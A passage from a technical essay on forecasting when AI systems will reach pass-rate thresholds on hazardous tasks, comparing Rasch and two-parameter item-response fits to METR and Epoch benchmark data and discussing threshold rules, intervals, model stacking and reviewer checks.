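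They don't fit a version with equal slopes. Their simple baseline estimates a task's difficulty from the share of systems that passed it, and a system's ability from the share of tasks it passed. This baseline has no slopes, but it isn't a Rasch fit. Only 51% of the possible results were available, and raw pass rates, unlike the Rasch model, don't account for some systems having attempted harder tasks than others. The baseline's poor performance therefore isn't evidence against equal slopes.

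Their estimates do show that slopes can differ widely between types of task, with a slope of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a set of professional work tasks. Their doubling time and their conversion from difficulty to human time imply that ability grew by about 1.7 units a year. At that rate, the pass rate on a task with the METR slope would rise from 5% to 50% in about five months, while the same rise would take about 19 months on a task with the GDPval slope. A fit with one slope for all tasks would have given the same wait for both.

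Part of this difference is an artifact. Liu and colleagues combined METR's repeated attempts into single outcomes, which can steepen the curves, and a language model graded the GDPval tasks, which can flatten them. The comparison is still a reason not to apply a slope estimated on software tasks to a hazardous task in another field with a different kind of grader.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each benchmark its own slope, but reports ability on a different scale. In that paper, Ho and colleagues forecast an ability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, which they convert into a 50% time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

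Their robustness checks change the curve's shape, the benchmark that fixes the scale and the selection of benchmarks, but none makes the slopes equal. When they randomly dropped some benchmarks, the growth rate ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. At those rates, the best systems would take between 2.7 and 4.1 years to go from GPT-5's 2.65 units to 4.4, so the choice of benchmarks alone can move the forecast date by more than a year.

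### The effect of task slopes on METR's data

None of these works uses both the Rasch model and the two-parameter model to forecast when AI systems will be able to do a hazardous task, although analysts have fitted each model separately to METR's data. Every version of the LessWrong reanalysis uses the same two-parameter likelihood, so its tables show the effect of the trend and of the definition of success, but not of letting slopes differ between tasks. The post suggests that more flexible slopes, varying by system or over time, probably wouldn't change the results much, but it doesn't try the simpler alternative of equal slopes.

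The main model in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* supplies the equal-slope side of the comparison, since it has one slope for all tasks and systems, as does the Rasch fit in *CurveShift*. Unlike the reanalysis, however, it also lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, which mainly improved the estimates for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and it allows for similar outcomes in repeated attempts at a task. Comparing its horizons with those of the reanalysis would therefore mix the effect of task slopes with the effects of these two differences.

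The reanalysis still allows a rough estimate of how much a task's slope matters. On its linear trend, a task of average difficulty goes from 50% to 80% success in about five months, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds, or about 3.3 a year. If a hazardous task improved at this rate, its pass rate would rise from 5% to 50% in about 11 months. Because the post rounds its dates to the month, the true figure could be from 8 to 13 months.

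| Assumption about the hazardous task's slope | Wait from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|
| Twice the typical task slope | 5 months |
| Typical task slope | 11 months |
| Half the typical task slope | 21 months |
| METR's shared slope for systems | 22 months |

A Rasch forecast would give the hazardous task the typical slope. If the task's true slope were half of that, the forecast would be almost a year too early, and if it were double, about five months too late. Both errors would exceed the 2.5-month difference from METR's choice of curve at 50% success, but would be smaller than the 20-month difference between the two definitions of 80% success on a linear trend.

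The last row shows a mistake that a forecaster could easily make. METR's shared slope of 0.84 describes how a system's pass rate changes with task length across tasks of mixed difficulty, and that mix flattens the curve. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, this slope corresponds to a gain of only 1.6 log-odds a year. Using it for a single task would double the predicted wait, even if all tasks had the same slope.

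An analyst could compare the two models directly with little extra work by rerunning the reanalysis with one slope for all tasks, changing nothing else, and recalculating the crossing dates. The same two fits could also give dates for individual cybersecurity tasks in METR's suite that systems pass only occasionally.

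## Reporting a crossing date that depends on the slope

A forecaster who fits both models ends up with several dates for the same task. The following procedure shows readers how far apart the dates are and which assumptions separate them:

1. State the threshold as a pass rate on named tasks.
2. Fit the Rasch model and a partially pooled two-parameter model, then repeat the fit with the hazardous task's slope pinned at several values.
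3. Convert each fit to the log-odds the task gains per year.
4. Simulate crossing dates from each fit.
5. Report the dates side by side, or combine them with weights based on hold-out scores.

### Stating the threshold

AI companies' safety thresholds rarely include a pass rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies word their published thresholds. One of OpenAI's criteria for its "High" cyber level is "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". One could argue that a system meets this criterion if it succeeds 10% of the time, or only if it succeeds 90% of the time, so the criterion has no single crossing date.

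They propose a more exact threshold based on TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with the scaffold, the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) fixed in advance. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A forecast that leaves out the budget could therefore be years off for an attacker who uses more or fewer tokens than the evaluators did.

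A system crosses this threshold when the lower confidence limit on its completion rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose the rule so that a single lucky run wouldn't decide the result, but one completion in any number of trials puts the exact lower limit above zero. One completion in ten trials gives a limit of 0.25%. A system with a true pass rate of 5% would therefore cross the threshold in 40% of ten-trial evaluations, and one with a rate of 7% would cross it in about half. Requiring a lower limit above 5% would take three completions in ten.

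A forecaster has to predict when the threshold will be crossed as the rule defines it. If a task's pass rate is 5% today and its log-odds rise by one a year, the pass rate will reach 7% in about four months and 50% in 2.9 years. If the rule takes effect at the first success, a forecaster who reads "can complete the attack" as a 50% pass rate will predict a date more than two years too late.

### Converting each fit to log-odds per year

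The Rasch fit gives the crossing date under equal slopes. The partially pooled fit gives a range of dates, based on how much slopes vary among the other tasks. The fits with pinned slopes show how the date changes when only the slope changes, which is most useful when a task has too few passes to estimate its slope.

The analyst should choose the pinned values before seeing the dates. *CurveShift* fixed its grid in advance and took its main result from equal slopes, the grid value least favorable to its claim. For a hazard forecast, the grid must also extend well above the typical slope, because steep slopes bring the date forward when today's pass rate is known. A grid of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the typical slope is a reasonable start. If slopes have a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5, about 83% fall in that range.

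The next step is to multiply the task's slope by the growth rate from the same fit, which gives the yearly rise in the log-odds of success. Suppose a Rasch fit has a slope of 1 and growth of 1 unit a year, while a pooled fit on another scale gives the task a slope of 2.6 and growth of 0.5. The log-odds rise by 1.0 a year in the Rasch fit and 1.3 in the pooled fit, so the probability of success takes 2.9 and 2.3 years, respectively, to rise from 5% to 50%. Comparing the slopes alone would suggest that the wait in the pooled fit is less than half as long as in the Rasch fit.

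A Bayesian fit produces many draws, each a plausible set of values for all the parameters. The analyst should multiply slope and growth within each draw, because their errors partly cancel. A draw that stretches the ability scale has faster growth and shallower slopes. Pairing slopes and growth rates from different draws would lose this cancellation and usually make the interval too wide.

### The interval for one task

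Suppose today's best system passes a task 5% of the time, and evaluators have run it often enough to know this rate precisely. The typical slope is 1. The growth rate has a median of one unit a year and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.25, so it has a 90% chance of being between 0.66 and 1.51. This range is set wider than the confidence interval that Ho and colleagues give for past growth (a log-scale standard deviation of about 0.1) because future growth may differ.

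By the date formula, the wait to 50% is 2.94/(a·g) years. If the logarithms of the slope and growth rate are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σₐ and σ_g, the 90% interval for the wait is

**2.94 · exp(±1.645 · √(σₐ² + σ_g²))**

Equal slopes make σₐ zero. The pooled fit in the table has σₐ = 0.5.

| Fit | Median log-odds per year | Median wait to 50% | 90% interval | Chance of crossing within 2 years |
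|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1.0 | 2.9 years | 2.0 to 4.4 | 6% |
| Partially pooled | 1.0 | 2.9 years | 1.2 to 7.4 | 24% |
| Slope pinned at 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 years | 3.9 to 8.9 | under 0.1% |
| Slope pinned at 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 years | 1.0 to 2.2 | 89% |

The Rasch and pooled fits have the same median, but the Rasch interval is much narrower because the model sets the variation in slopes to zero before fitting, not because there is better evidence about the task. The interval would be just as narrow if the true slopes differed tenfold. More data on the systems would narrow the interval further by improving the growth estimate, but wouldn't show that this task has the typical slope.

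The wider interval also depends on an assumption unless the analyst estimated the spread of 0.5 from comparable tasks. A spread estimated from short multiple-choice questions gives little information about a network attack. The shared median is also a simplification, because the pooled median could be well below 2.9 years if the hazardous task is a chain of many steps and the analyst lets the typical slope depend on task design.

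The difference in the last column can change a decision. Someone who would start preparing safeguards once the chance of crossing within two years reached one in ten would act on the pooled forecast but not the Rasch forecast, even though both give the same median date.

The slope accounts for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait. Halving the slope's standard deviation would narrow the pooled interval to 1.6–5.3 years, while halving the standard deviation for growth would narrow it only to 1.3–6.9 years. A better estimate of the task's slope would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of growth. Uncertainty in today's pass rate has a smaller effect. If the 5% pass rate came from 100 attempts, the Rasch interval would be about 1.8–4.7 years and the pooled interval about 1.1–7.5 years.

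### The rule for a set of tasks

Now suppose a threshold covers ten tasks, all with a pass rate of 5% today. With growth of exactly one unit a year and equal slopes, they all reach 50% together after 2.9 years. If the slopes instead have a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5, a typical set of ten gives these waits:

| Rule | Equal slopes | Varying slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Any task reaches 50% | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
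| The average pass rate reaches 50% | 2.9 years | 2.8 years |
| Every task reaches 50% | 2.9 years | 6.4 years |
| The average pass rate reaches 80% | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |

A threshold defined only as "can do these tasks at 50%" could therefore have crossing dates five years apart, depending on which 50% rule is used. This ambiguity does not show up in the equal-slope forecast, because all three rules give the same date there.

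The right rule depends on the hazard. The first crossing matters if each task is a separate way to cause the same harm, while the last crossing matters if an attacker needs all ten skills. Even then, a 50% pass rate on each task would give only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at all ten if the attempts were independent. The average suits a broad measure of skill, but it can stay low while one dangerous task becomes easy.

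The size of the set also affects the "any task" and "every task" rules. With fifty such tasks instead of ten, the first would typically cross after about 1.0 year and the last after 9.1 years. Evaluators could therefore bring the "any task" date forward by adding tasks, without any change in AI systems.

In a simulation, each run should draw one growth rate for all the tasks and a separate slope for each task, because faster progress affects them all. With the uncertainty about growth given earlier, the 90% interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.5 years for the first crossing and 3.4 to 12 years for the last. Drawing a separate growth rate for each task would exaggerate the gap between the first and last crossings, which would typically come after 1.2 and 7.0 years.

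### False early crossings

Errors in the slope estimates can produce the same pattern as real variation. If all ten true slopes were 1 and the fit estimated each with a log-scale error of 0.5, the forecast would put the first crossing at 1.4 years, although no task would actually cross before 2.9 years. The steepest estimates are the most suspect, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that such slopes shrink considerably when refitted on other systems.

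Real variation and estimation errors usually occur together. Suppose each has a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares three ways to forecast the first crossing among the ten tasks.

| Slopes used | Forecast of the first crossing |
|---|---|
| Separate estimates without pooling | 1.0 year |
| Pooled estimates, one per task | 1.7 years |
| Many draws from the pooled fit | 1.4 years |

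Without pooling, the forecast is too early, because the slope of the task that looks steepest is probably overestimated. That task would typically take 1.7 years to cross, as its pooled estimate predicts. But pooling pulls all the estimates together, and another task may turn out to be steeper and cross first. To account for this, a forecaster can draw a full set of slopes many times and record the earliest crossing in each draw, which gives the correct typical wait of 1.4 years. Because the draws don't reveal which task will cross first, the forecaster should be more confident in a date for the set than in a date for a particular task.

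### Weighting the fits

A reader may want one distribution of dates instead of four. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, compare several ways to combine statistical models. Ideally, they would instead build a larger model that contains each candidate as a special case.

The partially pooled model already combines equal and separate slopes, since the Rasch and unrestrained two-parameter models are its two extremes. If the data support a pooled fit, averaging it with a Rasch fit would count the case for equal slopes twice. Weighted averaging is more useful for choices the pooled model leaves out, such as the shape of the task's curve.

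Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its probability given the data. Yao and colleagues note that if no candidate model is true, the method eventually gives all the weight to the one closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better. They also note that the weights depend heavily on priors that hardly affect the estimates. Widening an almost flat prior on one parameter from a scale of 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. If 200 slopes each had such a prior, the same change would divide the two-parameter model's probability by 10²⁰⁰.

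Another method makes each model's weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2). On the AdvBench results discussed earlier, AIC is 1,005 points lower for the two-parameter model, with its separate slopes, so that model would receive practically all the weight. Using BIC in the same formula would give practically all the weight to the Rasch model instead.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction score best on held-out results. With wₖ as the weight of model k, it maximizes

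Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, model k)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each model predicts result yᵢ from all the other results, y₋ᵢ.

Suppose there are ten held-out results. The Rasch model predicts six of them better, and the two-parameter model predicts the other four better:

| Probability given to what happened | Rasch | Two-parameter | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six results | 60% | 30% | 45% |
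| Each of four results | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Total log score | −9.5 | −9.3 | −8.5 |

Stacking gives the models equal weight here, and the mixture scores better than either model alone. The weights would be the same with a hundred results in the same proportions. Weights based on each model's total score would instead give the two-parameter model 56% with ten results and 91% with a hundred. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) also uses stacking to account for uncertainty about which model is right, in educational assessment.

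When a forecast combines fits with different slopes, averaging their crossing dates gives a different answer from averaging their predicted pass rates. Suppose slopes of 0.5 and 2 get equal weight, the pass rate today is 5%, and ability grows by one unit a year. The two fits reach a 50% pass rate after 5.9 and 1.5 years, which average 3.7 years. The average of their predicted pass rates reaches 50% after 2.4 years. Neither fit predicts a crossing at 2.4 or 3.7 years, so a forecaster should report the whole distribution of crossing dates, which here has two separate peaks.

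### If no hold-out data reach the hard tasks

Hold-out weights are only as relevant to hazardous tasks as the results used to compute them. Suppose one fit predicts a 0.1% pass rate on a hazardous task and another predicts 0.3%. If later systems fail all forty attempts, that result is only 1.08 times as probable under the first fit as under the second. But if the first fit also scored ten points better on easy tasks, weights based on total scores would give it more than 99.99%. Stacking could also favor it strongly, and in both cases almost all the evidence would come from tasks that aren't hazardous.

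*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) addresses part of this problem by letting the model weights vary with the inputs and partially pooling those weights. A forecaster could use it to give the Rasch model more weight on easy tasks and the two-parameter model more on hard ones. But if no results on hard tasks distinguish the models, the weights for those tasks still come from easier tasks or from the prior.

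The choice of score also matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* uses a score that tests predictions at one chosen pass rate q. It penalizes a prediction above q by q if the attempt fails, and a prediction below q by 1 − q if the attempt passes. For an 80% threshold, the penalties are 0.8 and 0.2. For a hazard that matters at a 10% pass rate, they are 0.1 and 0.9, so the penalty for missing a success is nine times the penalty for a false alarm. Because the score is noisy at a single level, the study averages it over a narrow range, such as 45% to 55%.

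A score at the threshold helps distinguish the two fits on tasks that systems have begun to pass. While both fits predict pass rates below q, they get the same score whatever happens, so for a task with a 5% pass rate today, a score at the 50% level may not distinguish them for years. Until then, reporting both crossing dates side by side is better than weighting them, since any weights would mostly reflect how the fits performed on other tasks.

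### Signs of an unreliable date

If the prior determines the date, the slope's distribution looks much the same after the fit as before it. Suppose the prior has a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5 and the task's own results have a standard error of 1.0 on the same scale. The prior then gets 80% of the weight in the estimate, and doubling its median would cut the wait from 2.9 to 1.7 years without any new evidence. The LessWrong reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives a clear example from fitting a trend that becomes infinite at some future date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, and the post concluded that the data provide no information about it.

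Slopes from fits on different scales can differ by a large factor even if the fits imply similar dates. Comparing log-odds per year removes this problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) solves a related problem by putting ability estimates from different half-years on one scale. It fits all the results once, then fixes each task's slope, difficulty and guessing floor. For each half-year, it re-estimates abilities using only the tasks that at least one of the three best systems from the previous half-year failed. Because the first fit includes the later systems, a forecaster testing past predictions would have to estimate the task parameters using only systems released before the cut-off.

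A report may also give a 50% date when the rule requires 80%. The two dates should differ by 1.39/(a·g) years, which is 1.4 years if the log-odds of success rise by one a year and 2.8 years if they rise half as fast. A report that gives the same date for both levels has left out this adjustment. A sensitivity check at 50% cannot replace one at 80%, because the same change in method can make one date later and the other earlier, as with many of METR's alternative fits.

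Curves fitted only to near-zero pass rates are harder to spot, because they can match every observation. The warning sign is that no system in the data passes the task more than about 10% of the time, and refitting with another curve shape changes the crossing date but fits the data about as well. The estimation method can also add error. In *CurveShift*'s simulation, the estimated slopes were too shallow, which would turn a wait of 2.9 years into 3.5 years with pass counts and 6.0 years with combined outcomes.

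An analyst can measure this error by simulating results with a known slope and the actual numbers of attempts, then fitting the simulated results. The fit has to repeat every step of the real analysis. *CurveShift* first tested its estimate of the era effect with abilities held at their true values and found a small negative bias. When it re-estimated the abilities, as in the real analysis, the bias was positive.

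### What a reviewer should ask to see

METR's March 2026 note is a useful example of how to report sensitivity. A table near the start lists each main source of uncertainty with a description and the size of its effect. The note shows alternative fits side by side for Claude Opus 4.6, the system most sensitive to the choice of curve, and an appendix shows them for the other systems. The note also lists reasonable changes that METR didn't test, so readers can see what the sensitivity analysis doesn't cover.

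For a crossing date on a hazardous task, a reviewer should ask for:

- the number of passes and attempts by each system, with its release date, scaffold and token budget
- the exact threshold, including the rule for a set of tasks
- the log-odds gained per year under each fit, and the resulting dates and intervals
- the date if the task's slope is twice the typical value
- the slope's distribution before and after the fit
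- each fit's score on later systems' attempts at hard tasks, or a statement that no such results exist
- the other specifications the analyst tried, and which choices came before the dates were known

The last item matters because an analyst can try many fits and publish the one with the most convincing date. *CurveShift* says that its team tried many specifications before settling on a design, and tells readers to discount its p-values accordingly.

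A reviewer can also use the pass counts and the log-odds per year to check the central date by hand. If the best system passed 5 of 100 attempts and the log-odds of passing the task rise by 1.0 a year, a 50% pass rate should be about 2.9 years away. If the published date is far from that, the forecaster should explain why the fitted pass rate for today differs from the measured one, or why progress on the task should speed up or slow down.
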